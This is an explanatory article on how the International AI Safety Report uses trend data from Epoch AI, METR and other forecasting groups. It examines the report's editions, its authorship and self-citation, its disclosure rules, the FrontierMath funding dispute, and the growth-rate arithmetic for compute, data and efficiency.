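# How the International AI Safety Report Uses Evidence from AI Forecasting Groups

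## The Report, its editions and the groups that supply its trend data

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications that summarise scientific research on advanced artificial intelligence for governments. It focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming or producing images. Each full edition covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series, and about 30 governments nominate experts to advise him.

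Governments considering rules for AI need some idea of how capable the systems will be in two or five years, but they have to decide before the evidence is complete. The 2026 edition of the Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The Report's forward-looking passages therefore rely on what researchers can already measure, chiefly how fast the inputs to AI and the performance of AI systems have been growing. Few organisations measure these trends, and the Report's figures come largely from two of them, Epoch AI and METR. The 2026 edition added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The reliability of a trend claim in the Report depends on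 how these groups produced their numbers and how the Report's writers used them.

### The mandate and the editions

The series began with the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 countries and the European Union were represented. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that closed the summit, the participants agreed to support an independent report on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. The statement ruled out policy recommendations and limited the writers to summarising existing research. This limit largely explains why they depend on outside groups. They have no measurement programme of their own, so the growth rates in the Report are normally estimates made by others.

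The Interim Report, formally titled *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. It had contributions from 75 experts and took about six months. The first full edition, the 2025 Report, followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) involved 96 experts and gave more room to gaps in the evidence, a change Bengio says in his foreword was made for policymakers.

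In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks, so short Key Updates are meant to fill the gap between the Report's yearly editions. The First Key Update, published in October 2025, covers AI capabilities and their implications for several risks. The Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covers technical safeguards and risk management, so it matters less for trend claims.

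The 2026 Report appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It narrows the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the 2025 chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. It keeps the chapter on future capabilities but changes the title from "Capabilities in coming years" to "Capabilities by 2030". Most of the material from the forecasting groups is in that chapter and the one just before it, on current capabilities.

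The Report is narrower in scope than the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 also covered human rights, culture, education and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The 2026 Report still seems to be the latest in the series as of early December 2026. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, counts two Key Updates since January 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-linked survey of AI governance from November 2026, cites the February edition with an access date of 21 October. This evidence is indirect, and both sources could have missed a newer update. There also seems to be no published plan for a 2027 edition.

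### How an edition is made

In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules. The Chair picks the writing group and has the final say on scope, content and wording. The Chair also appoints Senior Advisers, mostly established academics, to guide the writers. Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which must meet at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If the Panel's members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects can ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix. These rules formally covered only the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. However, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice that officials updated in July 2025 while the next edition was in preparation, still describes the Panel as advisory and mentions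 the option to record dissent.

The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration when it announced the rules, but governments have less control over the Report than over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. They approve those summaries line by line, whereas their nominees only give technical feedback on the Report. "Backed by 30 governments" therefore means that the governments support the process, not that any of them has signed off on a particular growth rate.

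The governments represented also change between editions. The Panel for the 2025 Report had a member from the US Department of Commerce. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated representatives for the 2026 edition. It lists the 29 countries, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, is not among them.

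More than 30 people wrote the 2026 Report, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they knew about. The team then sent the combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build systems that the Report assesses, and this may concern some readers. As a safeguard, the writers were free to reject comments. Bengio and colleagues say that they incorporate feedback "where appropriate" and that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report also state that the writers had full discretion.

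A secretariat handles recruitment and meetings and collects comments. It is based in the UK's AI Security Institute and has more staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this arrangement as temporary until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

### Compute, efficiency and growth rates

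Almost every trend claim in the Report uses the same few quantities. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, so computing 1.5 × 3.2 + 0.7 takes two FLOP.

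As a rule of thumb, training most language models takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. A small model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a developer makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, the compute rises a hundredfold, to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This is an increase of two orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Scaling is the practice of improving models by training them with more compute and data in this way.

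Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute. After a 3x gain, a developer needs only 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach performance that used to take 9 × 10²⁰. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so four times the compute used three times as efficiently is equivalent to about twelve times the compute with the old method. The Interim Report gives yearly increases for leading models of about 4x in training compute, 2.5x in training dataset size and 1.5x to 3x in algorithmic efficiency. The compute and efficiency figures combine to an increase of between 6x and 12x a year. Multiplying by the 2.5x for data as well would count data twice, because the compute figure already includes the number of tokens.

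The Report's sources switch between expressing growth as an annual growth factor, such as 4x a year, and as a doubling time. A quantity that grows 4x in a year doubles twice, so its doubling time is six months. In general, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*, where *g* is the annual growth factor.

| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Total growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
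| 1.5x | 20.5 months | about 8x |
| 2x | 12 months | 32x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 243x |
| 4x | 6 months | 1,024x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 100,000x |

The last column shows why small differences in growth rate matter. Growth of 3x a year and growth of 4x a year sound similar, but after five years the totals differ by more than a factor of four. An extrapolation, meaning a projection that assumes a past growth rate continues, magnifies any error in the measured rate in the same way, even if the past rate does continue.

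Training compute also excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. Developers have found that letting a model use more compute on each problem, which is called inference scaling, improves its answers to difficult questions. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues attribute many of the largest recent gains to new techniques in the later stages of training, and they say extra compute at the time of answering improves accuracy too. They still consider initial training important, but a curve of training compute is now a less informative measure of overall progress than it was when the Interim Report came out.

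### The groups behind the numbers

Epoch AI is a research organisation that started in 2022 and is best known for measuring what goes into AI models. It maintains a public database of notable models, reaching back to the 1950s, with estimates of training compute, dataset size and cost. Developers seldom publish the compute figure, so Epoch usually has to estimate it. If a developer has disclosed the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch can use the rule of thumb above. Otherwise, it can start from the hardware. For example, a thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for ten days at 40% of their top speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. To get a growth rate, Epoch plots its estimates against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth looks like a straight line, and fits a line to them. The slope depends partly on which models are included, and the estimates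 for the most secretive developers can be quite uncertain. Epoch also collects scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. The First Key Update uses Epoch's chart of progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software engineering problems.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2022 as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. METR tests what AI agents (systems that carry out many steps with little supervision) can do without help. Since March 2025 it has published time horizons for AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a human. A system with a two-hour time horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a human two hours.

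The Forecasting Research Institute, also founded in 2022, studies how to get useful probabilities from human judgement rather than measuring AI systems. It grew out of the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who showed that some people forecast political events consistently better than others. Its researchers put precise questions to AI specialists and to "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, and score the answers once the outcome is known. A large tournament in 2022 covered risks to humanity, including AI, and since 2025 the institute has also run a regular survey of experts on AI progress. These forecasts give the Report opinions on whether a fitted trend will continue, which the trend itself cannot show, but nobody can yet score the opinions on distant questions.

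The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, contributes scenarios that describe several ways AI might develop by 2030. Governments can use a scenario to prepare for an outcome without settling how likely it is. In his foreword to the 2026 Report, Bengio says the writers drew on new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present "more specific scenarios and forecasts". Unusually, the OECD both supplies evidence to the Report and has a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel who reviews the drafts.

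Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics first published in 2017, also supplies trend data. It covers research, investment, benchmark results, public opinion and other topics, and takes much of its data from other organisations. Its data on the training compute of notable models come from Epoch AI, so citing the AI Index alongside Epoch on that subject adds no independent evidence.

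## Choosing the sources and the authors

Epoch AI staff were in the writing groups of the Interim Report, the 2025 Report and the 2026 Report, and some of the growth rates in those editions come from papers that the same people wrote. A reader may reasonably wonder whether the writers chose this evidence because it was the best available or because they knew it best. The lists of contributors and references help to answer this, but they do not show what anyone argued for in drafting meetings.

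### Epoch staff and sceptics among the contributors

The Interim Report had one writer from Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu. The 2025 Report had two, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, in a writing group of 28. Neither edition shows who drafted which chapter. Besiroglu and Ho may well have worked on the material about trends, since that is their speciality, but this is a guess.

The First Key Update had no Epoch author, though one of its writers, Nestor Maslej of Stanford, had co-written an Epoch study of training costs. Maslej has also edited the AI Index. In the Update's acknowledgements, Bengio thanks five people for comments, at least two of whom had written for Epoch before. Jean-Stanislas Denain co-wrote a 2023 Epoch report on improving models without retraining them, and Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote an Epoch study of trends in computer hardware. The acknowledgements give no affiliations, so it is unclear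 whether Denain commented as a member of Epoch's staff.

Ho returned as a writer for the 2026 Report, which also lists about 70 informal reviewers. They include Denain, Hobbhahn, Epoch co-founder Jaime Sevilla, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely rapid progress. Again, the list does not show which passages each person read.

No one on the staff of METR or the Forecasting Research Institute has been in the writing group of any of these four publications. The closest link between either group and the Report is probably Paul Christiano, a Senior Adviser to the Interim Report, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Concerns about writers judging their own work therefore apply mainly to Epoch.

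People who doubt that AI will transform society quickly have also taken part. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI, was a Senior Adviser to all four publications. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was a writer for the 2025 and 2026 Reports. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who expects AI to have modest effects on productivity over the next decade, has been a Senior Adviser since the 2025 Report. Deborah Raji, who helped write the first two editions, is a prominent critic of how AI researchers use benchmarks, and the Interim Report cites her work on this in its chapter on assessment.

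Their presence makes it less likely that an enthusiastic reading of the trends went unchallenged. It does not mean that they endorse the numbers, and the 2025 Report states that it does not represent the views of any particular contributor. Unlike the Epoch staff, Narayanan and Acemoglu could comment on drafts but did not write them, and the report's forward-looking section cites no study led by either of them or by Kapoor. This is partly because sceptics tend to question what measurements like Epoch's mean rather than produce their own. Narayanan's work, for example, does not offer an alternative estimate of how fast training compute is growing.

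### How often the editions cite Epoch AI and METR

The table below counts the numbered references in the part of each publication on capability trends. Each reference counts once, however many times it appears in the text, footnotes or figure captions of that part. A reference belongs to Epoch AI or METR if the group published it or its staff mainly wrote it. A reference counts as a writer's own if at least one of its authors was in the writing group for that publication. The last column counts references marked with an asterisk, which the Report uses for company-affiliated work.

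| Publication and part | All references | Epoch AI | Epoch works by a member of the writing group | METR | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, sections 2.3 and 2.4 | 111 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 33 |
| 2025 Report, section 1.3 | 154 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| First Key Update, "Capabilities" | 94 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 23 |

Epoch's share of the references is about 6% in Bengio's Interim Report, 9% in his 2025 Report and 3% in his First Key Update. The last figure is not quite comparable, because the Update describes current capabilities and has no section on future ones. METR's share rises from zero to about 4%, as its tests of AI agents became a standard way to describe progress. The 2025 figures for Epoch count one paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Without the duplicate, Besiroglu or Ho co-wrote five of the thirteen works.

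No forecasting group dominates on this measure, and AI companies have a much larger presence. About 40% of the references in the 2025 section have an asterisk, more than four times Epoch's share, because the companies publish much of the research on scaling and most of the documentation for their own models.

However, a count of references gives a background citation the same weight as the source of a headline number. In the 2025 Report, the only sources for the estimate that training compute grows about 4x a year are three Epoch references. The source for the estimate that algorithmic efficiency in language models improves about 3x a year is one Epoch paper, with Ho as first author and Besiroglu as second. One Epoch study, on whether training runs can keep growing until 2030, appears five times in the section but is counted once. Of the section's six figures, two show Epoch's work and one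 shows METR's. Without the Epoch references, the discussion of benchmarks and of the limits of current systems would be almost unchanged, but little would remain of the quantitative account of how fast training is growing.

Like the Epoch writers, other contributors cited their own work. At least eight other references in the same section are by Bengio, the scientific lead Sören Mindermann or other members of the writing group. They include two of the best-known benchmarks, MMLU, which Mantas Mazeika helped create, and GPQA, which Julian Michael helped create. Any report that recruits specialists will cite its own authors, and leaving out MMLU because Mazeika was in the writing group would have made the section worse.

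Self-citation is more of a concern when it supports one side of a disagreement between experts. The 2025 section reports the view that continued scaling could lead to AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Its only source for that view is an article in *Science* by Bengio, Mindermann and others, including several Senior Advisers. For the opposing view, the same paragraph cites four works by Melanie Mitchell, Yann LeCun, and Judea Pearl with Dana Mackenzie, none of whom contributed to the Report. Readers have to look up a reference number to discover that Bengio, the Report's Chair, is a party to the dispute.

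The Epoch case is milder, since a growth rate is easier to check than a view about human-level AI. But estimating a growth rate still requires judgement on questions such as which models to include and which years to fit. A writer who made those choices in the original study may not see them as open questions. The obvious remedy would be to mark references that a contributor wrote, as the Report already does for company research.

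### What the asterisk shows and what it misses

In the Interim Report, an asterisk means that an AI company published the work, or that at least half of a preprint's authors listed an AI company as their affiliation. A preprint is a paper posted online without waiting for peer review. Bengio's 2025 Report narrows the definition to for-profit AI companies. It adds that the label relies only on the affiliations printed in each publication and "should not be considered exhaustive". The First Key Update uses nearly the same rule.

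The asterisk is useful because it shows readers whether the developer reported a model's high test score, and few scientific reports provide even this information. For trend evidence, though, the asterisk discloses only one of several interests a source might have.

The asterisk marks references published by AI companies and does not cover philanthropic funding. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have both received major support from Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. This foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and treats risk from advanced AI as a priority. An Epoch reference can therefore appear without an asterisk even if its funders have opinions about AI.

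The asterisk also does not indicate peer review. Of the 30 references to Epoch and METR in the table above, the Report cites four as papers from peer-reviewed conferences, nine as preprints and seventeen as pages on the groups' own websites. Without an asterisk, a blog post and a conference paper look the same in the text. A paper's review status can also change. Epoch's study of whether AI developers will run out of human-written text was a preprint when Bengio cited it in the Interim Report, but it had passed review at a leading machine learning conference by the 2025 Report.

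The rule applies to company publications and preprints but not to journal articles, so even company work can have no asterisk. The first two editions both state that running AI models, as opposed to training them, accounted for 60% of the emissions from Google's AI infrastructure. The source has no asterisk because it is a journal article, although most of its authors worked at Google. The article may well be accurate, and it is hard to see who else could have measured this, but a reader would want to know who employed the authors.

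The team also seems to have applied the rule unevenly. Two of the fourteen Epoch references in the 2025 section have an asterisk, although Epoch is not a commercial developer of AI models. One of the two is an attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues to replicate a well-known result from Google DeepMind, which makes it an odd paper to label as company research. Conversely, Bengio's First Key Update omits the asterisk for Google DeepMind's announcement of its Genie 3 model, which DeepMind published on its own website. These slips are small, but they are a reason to treat the asterisk as a hint and to check the reference itself when a claim matters.

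### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

A dispute over the benchmark FrontierMath shows how an interest can stay hidden under these rules. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original, very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, with a paper that Besiroglu co-wrote. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

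The writing period for the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, including a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, up from around 2% for earlier models. Bengio added a Chair's note about o3 at the front of the Report, with a chart of scores on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath. The caption credits Epoch AI, the FrontierMath paper and OpenAI, among others, but does not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

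Epoch had not mentioned this either when it released FrontierMath. It first thanked OpenAI for its support in a revised version of the paper, posted on the day OpenAI announced o3, and few people noticed. The funding became widely known around 18 January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not been told about OpenAI's role. The 2025 Report came out on 29 January.

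Besiroglu replied for Epoch on the same forum. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it had been a mistake not to negotiate harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the problem set, including solutions, but said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use it for training. Epoch was also preparing a set of problems to withhold from OpenAI so that it could check results independently. In a longer statement later that month, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems.

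One concern is that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the problems. There is no public evidence that it did, but a verbal promise not to is weak protection. The other concern is that nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the score at the time of the Chair's note. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, which shows how much a developer's own figure can depend on the conditions of the test. The December result could still be accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more compute per problem, and the set of problems had changed too.

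The other concern is that the chart presented the test as one of the hardest in the field without telling readers that a developer reporting its own score had financed the test and could see most of it. The asterisk rule could not have helped, because it covers affiliations, not funding, Epoch is not an AI company, and Epoch staff and academic mathematicians wrote the paper. In any case, the caption gives its sources by name and year without asterisks, even for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

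It would be unfair to blame the Report for most of this. The funding became common knowledge about ten days before publication, when the document was probably close to final. Bengio's note describes the o3 figures as early results that the company had shared, and says there was no public information about what the model could do in real-world use. Other benchmarks in the chart, with different creators, would still support the conclusion that o3 was a large advance if FrontierMath were removed. But Besiroglu was both a writer of the Report and a senior member of the organisation that had kept the funding quiet. Although there is no sign that he was involved in the Chair's note, a rule requiring contributors to declare who had paid for the data in a chart would have given the team a reason to ask.

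### Is the range of sources too narrow?

Most of the remaining objections concern the overall selection of evidence. Relying on a few groups creates a risk of correlated error. If Epoch's method overstates the growth of training compute, the same mistake will affect the stated growth rate, the projection to 2030 and any estimate of power demand based on that projection. The three findings may seem to support each other even though they all depend on the same input.

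The usual defence is that few others collect these data. The references in Bengio's 2025 Report partly bear this out:

| Quantity | Epoch AI's evidence | Other evidence cited alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | Three references | None |
| Algorithmic efficiency in language models | One paper | None for language; OpenAI researchers on image recognition, and a separate study of game-playing |
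| Price of computing power | One study of AI hardware | An article by the economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton |
| Supply of text for training | One paper, in two versions | A study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues |

The writers included a second source for some quantities, but not for training compute or the efficiency of language models, the two most important numbers in the section. The lack of an alternative explains why they used Epoch's estimates, but it doesn't make those estimates more certain. If anything, a number that only one group has measured should have a wider margin of error than one that two teams have found independently.

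Epoch publishes its database, so anyone can download the list of models, remove the ones they distrust and fit the trend again. Most company research doesn't allow this. Outsiders can therefore check for mistakes in the analysis and for a convenient choice of dates. They are less able to catch errors in the underlying estimates, because they usually know no more than Epoch does about how much compute a secretive developer used.

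A second objection is that the selection encourages a compute-centred view of AI, in which progress is mainly a matter of larger training runs. The 2025 section opens with growth rates for compute, data, energy, algorithmic efficiency and hardware efficiency. All five describe what goes into training rather than what the resulting systems can do. A policymaker who remembers only these figures could easily conclude that capabilities are also growing by 4x a year, a claim that nobody has shown to be true and that may not have a clear meaning.

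In a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so rules based on the amount of compute are likely to become outdated. She was criticizing the thresholds in laws and executive orders, not the Report, but her argument also applies to any forecast that relies on compute. The 2025 Report cites her paper only for narrower points about scaling laws and the abilities that emerge in larger models.

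The writers were aware of the issue. The Interim Report describes a "compute-centric view of AI development" at some leading companies and links it to the discovery of scaling laws. The 2025 Report states that it is unclear how further growth in compute will translate into better capabilities. The First Key Update gives more space to new training techniques, tests of AI agents and studies of people at work. Its sources changed along with its subject, and it has fewer references to Epoch than to METR. This suggests that the earlier emphasis on compute came at least partly from what researchers could measure in 2024, and not only from who was in the writing group.

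The forecasting groups' funding could also tilt the evidence towards rapid progress. A foundation that considers advanced AI dangerous has reasons to support research on how soon it might arrive, and researchers who share that concern are more likely to apply for the jobs. This could bias the evidence without anyone falsifying data, because the people who choose the questions, carry out the studies and review the drafts might all find the same assumptions natural.

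The findings that the Report cites from these groups do not consistently point towards fast progress, which counts against a strong tilt in what the groups publish. The First Key Update includes a METR experiment in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The 2025 Report uses another METR study, in which AI agents beat human experts at research engineering when both had two hours or less, but lost to them when both had eight hours or more. Several of its Epoch references are about obstacles to progress, such as a shortage of text to train on and limits on how quickly chips can exchange data. The groups could still have a subtler bias in their choice of topics.

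The Report also makes limited use of social science in its trend sections. Nearly all the references in the 2025 section come from machine learning, with a few from energy, economics and the chip industry. This is natural for a question like the growth of training compute, but less satisfactory for claims about capability, which depend on deciding what a test score measures. Psychologists and educational researchers have worked on that problem for about a century. Bengio acknowledges the point in the First Key Update by citing a 2025 paper by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, who argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face. The Update also draws on workplace experiments, so the coverage has improved, though mainly for the effects of AI tools and not for the pace of progress.

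Researchers in poorer countries mostly join the process late, as reviewers. The 2026 Report names 33 people as lead writers, chapter leads, core writers or members of the writing group. Only one of them, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, lists an affiliation clearly outside Europe and North America. The reviewers come from a much wider range of countries. The Expert Advisory Panel has nominees from countries including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the outside reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda. These reviewers could question or correct a draft, but others had already chosen the evidence behind it.

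This makes little difference for some trends, since a training run uses the same amount of compute whoever measures it, but it matters more for capabilities. The First Key Update warns that most evaluations use only English and may overestimate how well the systems work in other languages. A statement that AI can now do a certain kind of task may therefore mislead readers in Kigali even if it is true in London. More researchers from the regions concerned might have produced separate figures instead of a general warning.

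The last reason to trust the Report's sources is that many outsiders review the drafts. Reviewers are good at catching claims that an expert would find implausible, and participants with opposing views have an incentive to look for them. They seem to be worse at checking whether each reference supports its sentence. The Interim Report cites two references for a statement about constraints in the chip supply chain, and one of them is a survey of datasets for sign language AI. The 2025 Report cites the same survey, again as evidence of chip shortages. This is almost certainly a mix-up in the reference software, and the claim has other support. But the error survived two rounds of review and about eight months, so a reader who relies on one of the Report's numbers should check its source.

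## Stating growth rates for compute, data, efficiency and cost

By the time a growth rate reaches a policymaker, several people have usually shortened it. A research group publishes an estimate, the writers of the Report describe it in the body of a chapter, and then they condense it again for a summary. A reader who wants to check a rate can follow the same path backwards:

1. Copy the exact wording from the summary, or from the "Key information" box that opens the section.
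2. Find the rate in the body text. The boxes have no references, so only the body text leads to a source.
3. Look up the reference, and note who made the estimate and when.
4. In the original study, find the central estimate, the interval around it, the years it covers and the models it includes.

A range, a date or a condition can drop out at any step, as happens with the rate for algorithmic efficiency in Bengio's 2026 Report. The box at the start of the section on 2030 projects that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. The body text gives the same 2x to 6x as a rate of past improvement. The central estimate of 3x a year appears only near the end of the section, where the Report adds that the evidence cannot rule out rates from 2x to 6x. The source cited is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), which studied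 only the first stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. The box therefore presents the margin of error around a past rate as a forecast and omits the best estimate.

### The rates in each edition

The table shows the yearly growth rates in the trend sections of the three full-length editions.

| Quantity | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 4x | 5x, for the most compute-intensive models |
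| Training dataset size | 2.5x in the box, 10x every three years in the body text | 2.5x in the box, 10x every three years in the body text | 2.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x | 3x, with "higher uncertainty" | 2x to 6x, with 3x as the central estimate |
| Energy used for training | 3x | 3x | No rate |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x | 1.3x in the box, 1.35x more compute per dollar in the body text | No rate |

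Most of the differences between columns seem to come from different choices among the same evidence, not from changes in AI such as faster compute growth after 2024. For the 5x figure, the 2026 Report cites Epoch AI's web page on trends and a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and Eduardo Roldán, whose title already gives the growth for frontier models as "4-5x per year". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, takes from the same study a rate of 4.1x a year for notable models in general. The 2026 Report uses the upper end of the 4-5x range and limits the claim to the largest models, which is defensible but isn't evidence of an acceleration. The choice matters because five years of growth at 5x a year gives about three times as much compute as five years at 4x.

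The efficiency row changes for a similar reason. The Interim Report describes efficiency as rising tenfold every two to five years across image classification, game-playing and language modelling. That is 1.6x to 3.2x a year, close to the 1.5x to 3x in the box, so the range reflects differences between fields. For language alone, the Interim Report and the 2025 Report both cite the same study's finding that the required compute halves about every eight months. The 2025 box gives only this language figure, rounded to 3x a year. The 2026 Report's range looks similar to the Interim Report's, but it is a statistical interval for language models rather than a spread across fields.

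The table's rates for energy and hardware efficiency are partly tied to its rate for compute. The Interim Report's body text states that compute per dollar and energy efficiency each improve by roughly 30% a year. If compute grows 4x a year and each unit of energy yields 1.3 times as much compute, energy use grows about 3.1x, which matches the 3x in the table. An error in the compute rate would therefore carry over to the energy rate.

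The box also doesn't mention that its hardware figure of 1.3x a year excludes some of the improvement in chips. According to the Interim Report, chips gained a further 10x to 100x from circuits designed for AI and from number formats with fewer digits. The same edition estimates that compute per dollar rose between 50-fold and 200-fold over 15 years, or 1.3x to 1.4x a year, which also seems to exclude this gain. If the extra gain were spread evenly over those 15 years, the 1.3x rate would rise to between 1.5x and 1.8x a year.

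### How Epoch AI estimates compute and fits a trend

Epoch mainly estimates compute in two ways. It calculates the number of operations from the model's parameters and tokens, or multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Both methods work well when developers publish the inputs, but each missing input makes the estimate more uncertain. For example, a company might reveal that it used 20,000 chips of a known type but not for how long or how efficiently. If the run lasted between 60 and 100 days and the chips worked at 30% to 50% of their top speed, the highest estimate would be almost three times the lowest. For the most secretive developers, Epoch may have to rely on press reports or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

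According to a caption in Bengio's Interim Report, most of the estimates should be no more than twice or less than half the true figure. For recent models whose developers have not published the details, such as GPT-4, the margin widens to a factor of five. The 2025 Report repeats this under its own version of the chart, but the growth rates in the boxes are given without a margin of error.

The straight line that Epoch fits to these estimates has the equation:

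log₁₀(compute) = *a* + *b* × year

The yearly growth factor is then 10 to the power of the slope, *b*. A slope of 0.60 means 4x a year and a slope of 0.70 means 5x, so the 2025 and 2026 figures differ by only a modest change in slope.

Random errors have little effect on a trend line fitted to hundreds of models, since overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. Errors that affect all recent models in the same direction are more serious, and they distort the growth rate more over shorter periods. As a rough illustration using only the first and last points, if the estimate for the last model is five times too high, a true rate of 4x a year will look like 4.5x over 13 years but 6.8x over three years. The long-run rate is therefore fairly robust, while a claim that growth has recently sped up or slowed down needs much better data. The Interim Report warns that there is too little data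 to tell whether the trend has changed over a period as short as the 2020s. The passages on compute growth in the two later editions do not repeat this warning, though it would have been useful next to the move from 4x to 5x.

Estimated growth rates also depend on which models are included. Epoch counts a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had many users. A trend fitted to notable models describes the field in general. To see what the richest developers do, one can fit the trend to only the few largest models at each date. Gundlach and colleagues point out that considering only the top model at each date produces a steeper line. The newest flagship is not always the top model by training compute. The 2026 Report notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 scores higher on a range of benchmarks.

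### A ten-billion-fold increase

According to Bengio's Interim Report, notable models in 2010 used an average of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, while Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a published figure, used 10²⁵. This is a ten-billion-fold increase in compute over 13 years, or 5.9x a year. But the same section gives a growth rate of 4x a year, which would produce an increase of about 67 million-fold over the same period, smaller by a factor of about 150.

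Both figures could be correct, because the comparison starts from an average model and ends with the largest one, so it includes the gap between them as well as the growth of the field. The 2025 Report keeps the comparison and makes clear that it is between notable models and the largest ones, but does not mention that it implies faster growth than the 4x a year given in the same paragraph.

Another example in the Interim Report has the same problem. Google trained its Word2vec model in 2013 with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the report describes as around a billion times less than current frontier models. This implies growth of 6.6x to 7.9x a year, depending on whether "current" means 2023 or 2024. But Word2vec was a small model for representing the meanings of words, not an attempt at the largest system of its day, so the fitted line is a better guide to the growth rate than such pairs.

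### Two rates for the growth of training data

The first two editions give the growth rate of training data as 2.5x a year in the boxes but 10x every three years in the body text. The second rate is equivalent to 2.15x a year. Over five years, a dataset would grow to about 98 times its original size at the higher rate and about 46 times at the lower.

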